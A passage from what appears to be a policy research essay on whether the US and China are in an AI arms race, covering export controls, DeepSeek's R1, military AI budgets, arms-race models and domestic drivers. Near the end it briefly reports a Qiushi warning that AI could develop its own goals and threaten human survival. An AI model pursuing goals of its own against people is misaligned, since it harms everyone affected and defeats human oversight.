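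This is good evidence that Chinese firms changed suppliers, and the delay of about eight months before equipment exports rose is plausible for such large orders. It is less clear why they bought so much. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so the extra purchases did more than replace lost American machines. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, or carrying out factory plans made years earlier. Bonnet and colleagues think that long-planned industrial policy probably supported China's growing production capacity.

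An older rule allows a sharper comparison. In 2006 the Commerce Department drafted controls on 77 categories of products with military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's research spending rose 49 percent and its patent applications rose 41 percent relative to the second group's. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related patent applications more than quadrupled.

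The department looked first at military usefulness when it chose which products to drop, so the selection was not random. Beijing may have wanted to develop the militarily useful ones anyway. But a government push is a less likely explanation because the effect was concentrated in firms the state did not own.

Studies disagree on whether blacklisting makes firms less innovative. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, matched firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets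 by 36 percent, without making firms significantly more likely to fail. It also cites several papers in which listed firms became more innovative.

Both results could be right. Losing an imported part gives a firm a reason to invent a replacement, but losing American research partners reduces its ability to invent. Investors seem to have expected some of the lost business to go to Chinese companies. The event study in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* tracked share prices from ten days before a listing to ten days after and found abnormal gains of 3.48 percent for the listed firms' Chinese suppliers and abnormal losses of 2.93 percent for their American ones. But Chinese chip stocks fell sharply after the country-wide controls of October 2022 because investors expected chip designers and manufacturers to lose access to key components, according to Caixin's *Chinese Semiconductor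 Stocks Nosedive as U.S. Tightens Chip Export Controls* (2022).

Only one of these event studies examines AI directly. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy dates. For projects related to language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. They interpret this as a turn toward open models that nobody can cut off.

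The timing makes this result shaky. Each event is compared with the week before it, which for October 7, 2022, was mostly China's National Day holiday, when fewer people work. Some of the rise could therefore be developers returning to work. A further comparison with projects unrelated to language models should remove much of this effect, but the 0.143 figure does not include it. Jin and colleagues also inferred each developer's country from the hour of day, which probably put many Europeans in the Chinese series.

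### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recount. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around U.S. export controls. In April the Trump administration required a license to export Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion.

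The H20 decision is fairly good evidence of a reaction. Washington had tightened its chip rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, so another round was likely eventually, but this one came only four months after the last. Kot notes press reports that linked new restrictions to alleged ties between DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese military, although public evidence of them was limited.

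American firms were already planning large AI investments before R1 came out. Microsoft said on January 3, 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, the day after R1's release, but a project of that size must have been planned earlier. American firms did raise their budgets further during 2025. But Alibaba, which had no reason to fear a Chinese model putting China ahead, also announced its three-year spending plan that February. R1 showed companies in both countries and elsewhere that good reasoning models were cheaper to build than they had thought, which explains the spending at least as well as rivalry does.

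### The loosening of American controls

In July 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and a later deal gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. He said this would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI. The revenue and Nvidia's lobbying could explain the decision even if China's behavior had not changed.

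If China were replacing American chips with its own only in response to the controls in force at the time, looser controls should have slowed the shift. Instead, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing also reportedly held up H200 imports before approving some purchases in January 2026. The Saudi and Emirati governments, by contrast, welcomed the chance to buy advanced Nvidia chips when Washington approved them for state-backed companies in both countries in November 2025.

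Beijing's behavior fits both the 2015 import-replacement goal, which is the strongest explanation that does not involve a reaction, and a reaction to what Washington might do next. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right. Beijing has watched the rules tighten four times and then loosen twice, so it has little reason to rely on the latest version. Cheap access to Nvidia's chips would also take customers from the Chinese manufacturers Beijing would need if the rules tightened again.

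### China's October 2026 draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft adds 40 technologies to an existing catalog, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 involve AI, including some designs for stacked AI chips and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The measure is purely regulatory and has no budget.

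The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) treated the draft as part of the rivalry with Washington. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials described it as routine management that targeted no particular country. The contents partly support the officials' description. Twelve of the additions concern solar power, in which China leads the world, and a country with more technology worth copying has more reason to guard it. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft also leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to their models abroad while keeping the know-how in China.

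Beijing had also revised the catalog in 2020, 2023 and 2025, so a revision in 2026 was not surprising, but a routine revision can still be a reaction. In August 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalog about three weeks after Trump moved to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, which depends on one. The 2026 draft has no trigger as obvious, and it came three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, an odd time to retaliate, so protecting a growing lead seems the more likely motive. Still, the draft suggests that Beijing now sees some value in denial too, whereas Kot had described China as relying mostly on industrial policy because it had little leverage over American AI companies.

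### Adding denial to the equations

Export controls are meant to slow a rival, but the basic Richardson equations include no way for country A to slow country B directly.

A denial term fixes this. Let u be the strength of A's controls on B. B's equation becomes:

dy/dt = lx − by + h − mu + su

The coefficient m measures how much the controls hold B back, so the denial term, −mu, has a negative sign. The coefficient s measures how much extra effort B makes to replace what it has lost, so that term is positive. If A tightens its controls as B grows, then u = qy, where q is positive, and the equation simplifies to:

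dy/dt = lx − [b + (m − s)q]y + h

The expression in square brackets replaces B's fatigue coefficient. An ordinary regression could therefore make a Chinese chip shortage look like a shortage of money or enthusiasm. It would also omit part of the American reaction, because q is not in the equation for American spending.

The table uses the earlier example of two countries that settle at 100, with fatigue of 0.3, reaction coefficients of 0.2 and grievances of 10. In the two cases with controls, q is 0.5.

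| Case | m | s | B's apparent fatigue | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Controls, no substitution | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 64 | 45 |
| Controls, strong substitution | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 200 | 250 |

In the second case, the controls work as their supporters hope, and A can also spend less because B is weaker. In the third, B more than replaces what it lost, and both sides end up with far more than they would have had without controls.

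The same controls could easily leave China with less compute and a larger research budget, so the effect a researcher finds could depend on what they measure. The drop in American chip exports and the shrinking of blacklisted firms are evidence for m, while the growth in research spending after the 2007 rule is evidence for s. In the H200 episode, substitution continued after the controls had loosened, so a better model would probably make s depend on the controls that Beijing expects, or on the tightest ones it has faced so far.

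Denial also costs the country that imposes it. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American export controls broadly separated the two countries' supply chains, and that the affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. In the model in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a government that cared only about its people's consumption would have no reason to impose such controls, even as relations with China worsened. Washington's willingness to accept these losses suggests that it cares about China's position as well as its own, as the arms race claim implies.

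### Which side is reacting

The evidence is strongest for China's reaction to American controls. Researchers using comparison groups have found effects only in this direction, and localization progressed slowly before the controls, which makes it hard to attribute all of the later change to the 2015 plan. But the studies measure equipment imports, patents and research at particular firms, and none shows that China's total AI effort is larger than it would have been without the controls.

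The American reaction to China is clear in chip policy, where the rules name China and officials say they want to hold it back. It is much weaker in spending, because companies had made some of their largest commitments before R1 appeared. A researcher measuring the American reaction should therefore look first at the strength of US chip controls, such as the most powerful chip China may legally buy each quarter, and then at US data centers.

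These five events are consistent with the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, because a government can work hard to escape a blockade without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence.

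## Military AI spending on its own

Under a strict definition, only the AI that armed forces buy could be part of an arms race. These purchases also suit the old methods of testing for arms races better than cloud spending does, because a government orders them and pays for them from its defense budget.

### Scharre's case against an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre used the definition of an arms race from Michael Wallace's 1979 study of disputes and wars. Under this definition, two or more countries must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or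 25 percent.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and linked policies, but he thought AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

This is a share, but Wallace's test is about growth, and Scharre gave no growth rate for military AI. The share still matters because a small item can hardly move a large total. For AI alone to raise the growth of the 2020 budget from 5 to 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to add $35 billion in a year, an eightfold increase in its AI spending. But a small item can grow very fast. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8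 billion in 2024, or 31 percent a year, although the 2024 figure was only about 0.2 percent of the defense budget. Scharre's numbers show that AI had not set off an arms race in defense spending as a whole, but not whether there was one within military AI.

He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he worried most about speed. If one military lets machines make decisions faster, others may automate to keep up, leaving everyone with less control over a war. Militaries may also rush their testing. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since argued that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI, as Lawfare recounts. Reactions like these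 would change test schedules and rules on human control but might barely affect a budget.

### American requests since then

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and the command systems that use it, and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The $58.5 billion alone would be 4.0 percent of the $1.45 trillion request, nearly six times the share that Scharre cited. The department also uses the phrase he rejected, saying it wants its own supercomputers "to win the AI arms race".

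Most of the increase may never be funded, because the AI request includes $46 billion of one-time money for government-owned computing that depends on a separate $350 billion budget bill. Senate appropriators were doubtful about that bill in June, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

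Without the $46 billion, the AI request is $12.5 billion, or 1.1 percent of the $1.1 trillion base budget. That is close to the roughly 1 percent Scharre gave in a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, where he described an "adoption competition" over which military can use the technology better.

Drone funding is just as uncertain. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request is in the base budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion. If Congress approves both amounts, the group will have about 18 times its 2026 funding but 7 percent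 of what the Pentagon requested.

### What is known of Chinese spending

China publishes a defense budget but no figure for military AI, and even its total military spending is uncertain. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* gives an official budget of about $246.5 billion and cites a 2025 Pentagon estimate that real spending may be 32 to 63 percent higher. Applied to that budget, the estimate implies spending of $325 billion to $402 billion.

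The best evidence on military AI spending comes from contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. Because the PLA keeps much of its buying secret, CSET could estimate only a minimum for its AI spending, which was more than $1.6 billion a year. The South China Morning Post reported that the true figure could equal or exceed American spending.

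The share of contracts that involve AI does little to narrow the estimate of total spending, because an AI contract may be worth more or less than the average one. If AI accounted for 1.9 percent of the whole official budget, the total would be about $4.7 billion. The actual total could be lower, because much of the budget goes to pay and training, or higher, because of secret programs.

Later studies describe what the PLA wants better than what it spends. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related awards, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026). *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, but the PLA may never buy what it asks companies to propose. These studies and the 2020 study used different sets of documents, so their counts do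 not give a growth rate. A test for an arms race in military AI alone therefore lacks the data it needs for China.

### The growth rates against the thresholds

The next table sets the available figures beside each other. Growth is before inflation, and the years are fiscal years for the United States.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year | Share of defense budget in final year |
|---|---|---|---|
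| Pentagon's AI request | 2021 to 2024 | 31 percent | 0.2 percent |
| US military AI, including the $46 billion | 2020 to 2027 | 42 percent | 4.0 percent |
| US military AI, without the $46 billion | 2020 to 2027 | 14 percent | 1.1 percent |
| All US defense | 2025 to 2026 | 17 percent | – |
| All US defense, full request | 2026 to 2027 | 44 percent | – |
| All US defense, base request only | 2026 to 2027 | 9 percent | – |
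| All Chinese defense, official budget | 2023 to 2025 | 7.2 percent | – |
| Chinese military AI | – | Unknown | Unknown |

The two rows that start in 2020 use Scharre's $5 billion as their base. They probably overstate growth, because his figure covers only research and development, while the 2027 request includes purchases and command systems. Even so, American military AI spending has very likely grown faster than Wallace's 10 percent.

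AI spending is now large enough that it could affect total defense spending, which was not the case in 2020. The 2027 request includes more than $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, which is triple the 2026 level according to ExecutiveGov, an increase of about $49 billion. The $46 billion computing program had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to the military news site Defence Blog. Together these increases equal more than 9 percent of the 2026 defense budget. Most of that money depends on the bill that Rogers expects to fail.

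Growth in total American military spending is close to the arms race thresholds that Paul Diehl and later Douglas Gibler and his colleagues used. Diehl's rule requires growth to average 8 percent a year over three years, while Gibler's requires 8 percent in each of the three years. The military operated under a stopgap funding law for all of 2025, so spending probably grew less than 8 percent that year and would fail Gibler's rule. If spending was flat in 2025 and Congress passes only the base request for 2027, the three-year average is 8.7 percent, slightly above Diehl's threshold.

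But these figures are budgets, and the money can take years to be spent. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the last one-time package, the department had committed only half of it. Counting half of the one-time money for 2026 in that year and the rest in later years cuts 2026 growth from 17 to 8 percent.

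China narrowly fails both rules on its official figures, which show increases of 7.2 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it again planned to raise defense spending much faster than the economy was expected to grow, according to FDD's *China's Defense Budget Keeps Growing While Economy Contracts* (2026). A small error in the official figures could change the result. If real spending was 32 percent above the official budget at the start of the three years and 35 percent above it at the end, true growth averaged 8 percent. The Pentagon's range for hidden spending is about ten times as wide as that three-point difference, so the thresholds do not show whether China is in a mutual build-up.

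### Programs that answer a rival's program

Unlike a budget total, an individual program can show what planners are reacting to. The clearest American example is Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Defense One (2026) describes it as a strategic counter to China. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who announced it, said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon was therefore reacting to China's conventional forces, even though its response used AI. A regression of American military AI on Chinese military AI would miss this reaction, but one that used Chinese ships and missiles might detect it.

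Replicator, which the Pentagon had justified by naming China, stayed small and never got consistent funding. Congress criticized its slow progress, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The administration then asked for more than 240 times as much money for that group, but it gave broader reasons and named no specific adversary. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) cites lessons from "recent conflicts" to justify the drone money, and a White House document quoted by MeriTalk refers to drones from near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors.

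Domestic reasons partly explain the $46 billion for computing. The department says that its scattered clusters of chips are inefficient and too expensive to keep buying piecemeal, which would be true whatever China did. This explanation fits poorly with the department's talk of winning an arms race, though both motives could be real.

Some Chinese and American systems do match. The Decoder reports that China displayed autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have the same role. The PLA has also asked companies for drone swarms, and the Pentagon wants $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous systems work together.

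This resemblance is weak evidence that one side is reacting to the other, because any air force with expensive jets has its own reasons to want cheaper aircraft to take the risks. A Chinese request that cited an American program would be stronger evidence, as would an order that grew soon after the other side placed one. The thousands of PLA requests that Probasco and her colleagues collected would be a good place to look.

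### Ukraine as a common cause

Both militaries have been able to watch the war in Ukraine. Chatham House calls Russia's 2022 invasion a major factor in the renewed interest in military technology, because it showed how much an army could do with cheap drones and commercial satellite links. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars speed up military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities and spreading them. It says China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Meanwhile, Ukrainian drone experts have helped the American military defend against Iranian drones.

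If the war in Ukraine is a common cause of growth in American and Chinese military AI spending, countries outside the US-China rivalry should be spending more too, and they are. European Union members spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. By some estimates, venture investment in European AI with both civilian and military uses rose by around 80 percent between 2024 and 2025. Europe is a poor control group because it faces Russia directly, but it isn't arming because of a rivalry with China. American and Chinese spending on military AI would probably have grown after 2022 even if neither country had feared the other.

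The full-scale war in Ukraine cannot explain how the build-up began, because the Pentagon started its AI program Project Maven in 2017 and the PLA was buying AI equipment by 2020. But the war may have made the United States and China react more strongly to each other. A general who has seen what cheap drones did in Ukraine has more reason to worry about a rival that can make millions of them.

The American drone request fits both explanations. About $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites and other forces from drones, a need evident in both Ukraine and Iran. Another $13.5 billion would keep autonomous forces supplied under attack without military transport, which seems better suited to a war across the Pacific.

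### Civilian models in military use

Small military AI budgets could understate how much AI armed forces use, because they can use models that companies built for civilian customers. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers the Pentagon's 3 million staff commercial models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies had already paid to develop these models. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $6.8 billion for putting commercial and in-house AI into military systems and office work. That is less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026.

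Known contracts support part of this argument. Chatham House reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology firms between 2018 and 2022. That is more than $10 billion a year, twice the figure Scharre used for all military AI. The Pentagon probably spent much of it on ordinary cloud services and software. Even if all of it went to AI and none was already counted in Scharre's figure, AI would have been only about 2 percent of the 2020 budget.

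The Pentagon also cannot count on getting whatever the companies build. Anthropic's place on GenAI.mil came into doubt after a dispute with the White House over how the government could use the company's models. The Pentagon's request for $46 billion for its own infrastructure also suggests that civilian data centers do not meet the military's needs.

Under China's official doctrine, private companies are expected to help modernize the PLA. CSET's award notices suggest that the older defense industry still leads, since eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or defense research institutions. But newer civilian suppliers played what CSET called a "consequential" role, and Kot found that private companies made up most of the known suppliers in the 2020 sample. Private companies could be the majority of suppliers even if a few state suppliers dominate, because many of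 the private ones could be small.

Contracts are a poor test of direct adoption in China, however, because several leading Chinese labs let anyone download their models. A PLA unit that uses one may never sign a contract for it.

Because of direct adoption, a Chinese planner trying to judge American military AI would need to consider Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers as well as the Pentagon's budget. A regression using only the two countries' defense budgets would miss any reaction to those data centers. Civilian data centers are still not arms spending, since companies would have built most of them for their customers anyway.

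## Checking domestic and commercial explanations

The idea that American companies would have built most of their data centers whatever China did is a new version of an old argument about the Cold War. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, describes a debate, which became heated and took on ideological overtones, over whether countries buy arms mainly because of competition or because of processes inside each country. If internal processes mainly explain AI investment, the American and Chinese build-ups would look much as they do now even if neither country could see what the other was doing.

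### Arming for reasons at home

Smith uses the term "inner-directed" for Dieter Senghaas's view that each superpower armed for its own reasons. For example, an air force wants a successor to its current bomber, and a factory finishing one contract needs another, whether or not the enemy has built anything.

Smith summarizes Gleditsch's 1990 list of reasons for acquiring arms, which has four levels: interest groups inside a country, the kind of country it is (such as an authoritarian state or the leader of an alliance), its relations with other countries, and conditions that affect every country, such as a long economic upswing. Action and reaction is only one of the reasons that involve relations with other countries.

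All four levels have counterparts in AI. Cloud companies compete with each other and lobby for permits. A government that has promised growth needs new industries. The two countries are rivals, and both are in the same investment boom. The inward-driven account covers the first two levels, and testing it requires separating their effects from those of the rivalry.

### Rivals at home and abroad in one equation

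A researcher can put the domestic causes and the foreign rival into the same regression. For an American cloud company, the change in spending from one quarter to the next would be:

Δs(t) = g + d·D(t−1) + f·F(t−1) + p·P(t−1) − r·R(t−1) + e(t)

D is the latest rise in spending by the company's American competitors, and F is the latest rise by Chinese companies. P is expected profit, perhaps measured by orders customers have signed but not yet received. R is the cost of raising money. If the build-up is commercial, d, p and r should be clearly above zero and f should be close to zero. For a government, the researcher would replace profit with signs of economic weakness, such as unemployment, and check whether public money for AI follows those signs or the rival's progress.

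A small f would not be enough to dismiss the foreign rival's influence, because competition at home can amplify a foreign shock. Suppose that two American firms each add 10 cents for every extra dollar spent in China, and 50 cents for every extra dollar the other one spends. Once they have finished responding to each other, each firm has added 20 cents per extra Chinese dollar, double the direct effect. The regression would correctly estimate d as five times as large as f, yet none of this extra spending would have happened without the increase in China. Competition amplifies a rise in expected profit in the same way, so it also matters what first led the firms to spend more.

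### American firms and their investors

An American cloud company's largest competitor is also American. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending an average of about $180 billion each in 2026, more than the four big Chinese companies combined.

Executives' statements to investors mostly fit a commercial explanation. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, referring to Google's own position in a technological shift. Executives sometimes bring up China with investors too. Shortly after R1 appeared, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on an open-source standard and that, for national advantage, it should be an American one. Companies mention China far more when they address the government.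 OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan did so more than 30 times, according to Transformer. Investor calls are probably better evidence of why a company spends than comments to the government, since shareholders can sell if they dislike the reasons, although executives also have an incentive to make all spending sound profitable.

Companies' positions on export controls are harder to fake. Transformer reports that a trade group representing companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tighter controls, and that Nvidia called the controls misguided. Firms that believed they were racing China would presumably want China to have fewer chips. The industry is divided, since Anthropic wants tighter controls, but the companies that pay for most of the data centers oppose them.

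Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe in The Wire China a race to AGI among American companies. That race could follow Richardson's equations quite closely, with firms in place of countries. Each firm may fear that whoever reaches AGI first will take the market, and so respond to every increase by the others with one of its own.

Cheap borrowing explains less of the spending than one might expect. American interest rates stayed at their highest level in more than twenty years until September 2024, yet the big companies' capital spending rose by 56 percent that year. Willing shareholders are a better explanation. CSIS points out that American capital markets give companies like OpenAI high valuations despite limited revenue, and warns that investors can withdraw the money just as easily. A market crash would test this explanation. If American spending collapsed while Chinese companies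 kept building, investors' enthusiasm must have been the main cause of the American spending.

Capital spending in 2023 provides a smaller test of the same kind. In late 2022 Washington adopted the goal of leading China in advanced chips by as much as possible, but the big companies' capital spending fell by 3 percent the next year. They started building quickly only after ChatGPT, an American product, showed there were customers.

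The US government also has a domestic reason to want the boom to continue. CSIS reports that without spending on information processing equipment and software, a category that includes data centers, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Any administration would be reluctant to slow that spending, even if China had no AI industry.

### What Chinese planners want from AI

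China's most detailed statement of its AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. Transformer reports that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

The domestic problems are serious enough to explain a program like this. VandeHei notes that China's population has fallen for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and house prices have been falling for five years. Chinese planners list many of the same problems in the first chapter of the 15th Five-Year Plan. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, they describe sluggish demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and risky debts in real estate and local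 government.

The Five-Year Plan does mention AGI, or something like it, near the end of a sentence about AI agents, robots and other technologies, where it commits to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It takes "exploring" to mean that Beijing has neither a near-term date nor a favored method in mind. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that officials may also have been reluctant to build national strategy on a contested concept.

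The Chinese term for AGI can equally mean general-purpose AI. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter points out that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The reply is that a five-year plan carries more weight because it usually affects which officials get promoted. If so, local officials could put more effort into AGI than its half-sentence mention in the plan suggests.

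Readers of the plan disagree even about its tone. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, while Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions may be fair, because planners can mention AI often and still treat it as a tool for factories and hospitals.

The same plan also describes competition between major countries as more intense than ever and says China must gain the initiative in it. Williams (2025) notes that Xi Jinping has called innovation the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to end dependence on foreign technology, and according to Trivium China, an article in the Central Party School's journal explained that phrase by pointing to American and European chip subsidies. Chinese writers were openly using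 a rival's program to justify China's, but they also cited Europe's, which looks more like borrowing a method than answering a threat.

China's drive to spread AI through its economy probably has different causes from its drive for self-reliance in chips. Spreading AI fits domestic needs well and would make sense without an American rival, whereas chip self-reliance is much harder to explain without one.

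### Whether China is centralizing its compute

A state with far fewer good chips than its rival would have to concentrate them to reach AGI first. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

The Five-Year Plan mostly points toward spreading compute around. EUCLERA's translation has companies building computing centers on market terms, public bodies renting capacity, and small firms getting cheaper access. By the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity and more than 70 "computing corridors" around its main hubs, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). (One exaflop is a quintillion operations per second.)

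But the planners also want nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Scheduling alone would do little to advance AGI. It can send a hospital's job to an idle data center in another province, but training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which works much better at a single big site than across the country. The clusters would matter more. If Beijing builds them, reserving them for one or two labs would be good evidence of a state effort to reach AGI, while renting them out to manufacturers would fit the growth explanation.

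### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, although their government has not clearly asked for it. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it. Their funding is modest for that goal. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

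Chinese AI labs seem to worry mainly about one another. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes the labs in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as fighting each other just to survive. Zhipu (Z.AI) gets more than 60 percent of its revenue from systems installed on customers' premises, and MiniMax gets roughly 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. Graylin also thinks the labs began releasing models openly for commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products.

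Profit may be a worse guide to spending in China than in the United States, because local governments in China often support whole industries at once. In electric vehicles, this support crowded the market so much that total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS. If local governments are funding AI similarly, Chinese companies could keep building while earning little, and a researcher might mistake industrial policy for a determination to catch up with the United States.

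The best evidence of whether the state or the companies are in charge comes from cases where they want different things. Chinese labs want Nvidia's chips, which most of their models were designed to run on. Beijing has made companies seek approval before buying the H200, and Graylin reports that it has pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. In both cases the government accepted slower progress for its labs now to reduce their dependence on American chips later. That would be a strange choice for a government trying to reach AGI before the Americans, unless it thought AGI was still far away or expected Washington to cut off the chips again.

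### Kahl's case for different paths

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, makes the best-known case that the United States and China are not running the same race in *The Myth of the AI Race*. He argues that the competition is splitting into separate fields, and that a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models and put AI into machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had already counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and one to shape the world's AI market.

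If the paths are different, much of the Chinese build-up should continue even if American labs slow down, because a factory short of workers needs robots whether or not OpenAI is ahead. But Kahl's argument does not rule out an arms race, since cheap models and robots could still be China's indirect response to American strength in chips. Smith gives the example of castles and siege equipment, which differed because each side was responding to the other.

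Describing America as the inventor and China as the adopter also oversimplifies. China does lead in factory robots, with about 2 million in 2024, five times as many as the United States. For AI software, the surveys that CSIS collected contradict each other. One from 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A McKinsey survey in 2025 found the two regions level, and Microsoft estimated later that year that 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI, compared with 26.3 percent of Americans. China may have made adoption its goal without yet being better at it than the United States.

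Chinese discussion of very advanced AI has also changed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could improve explosively, develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

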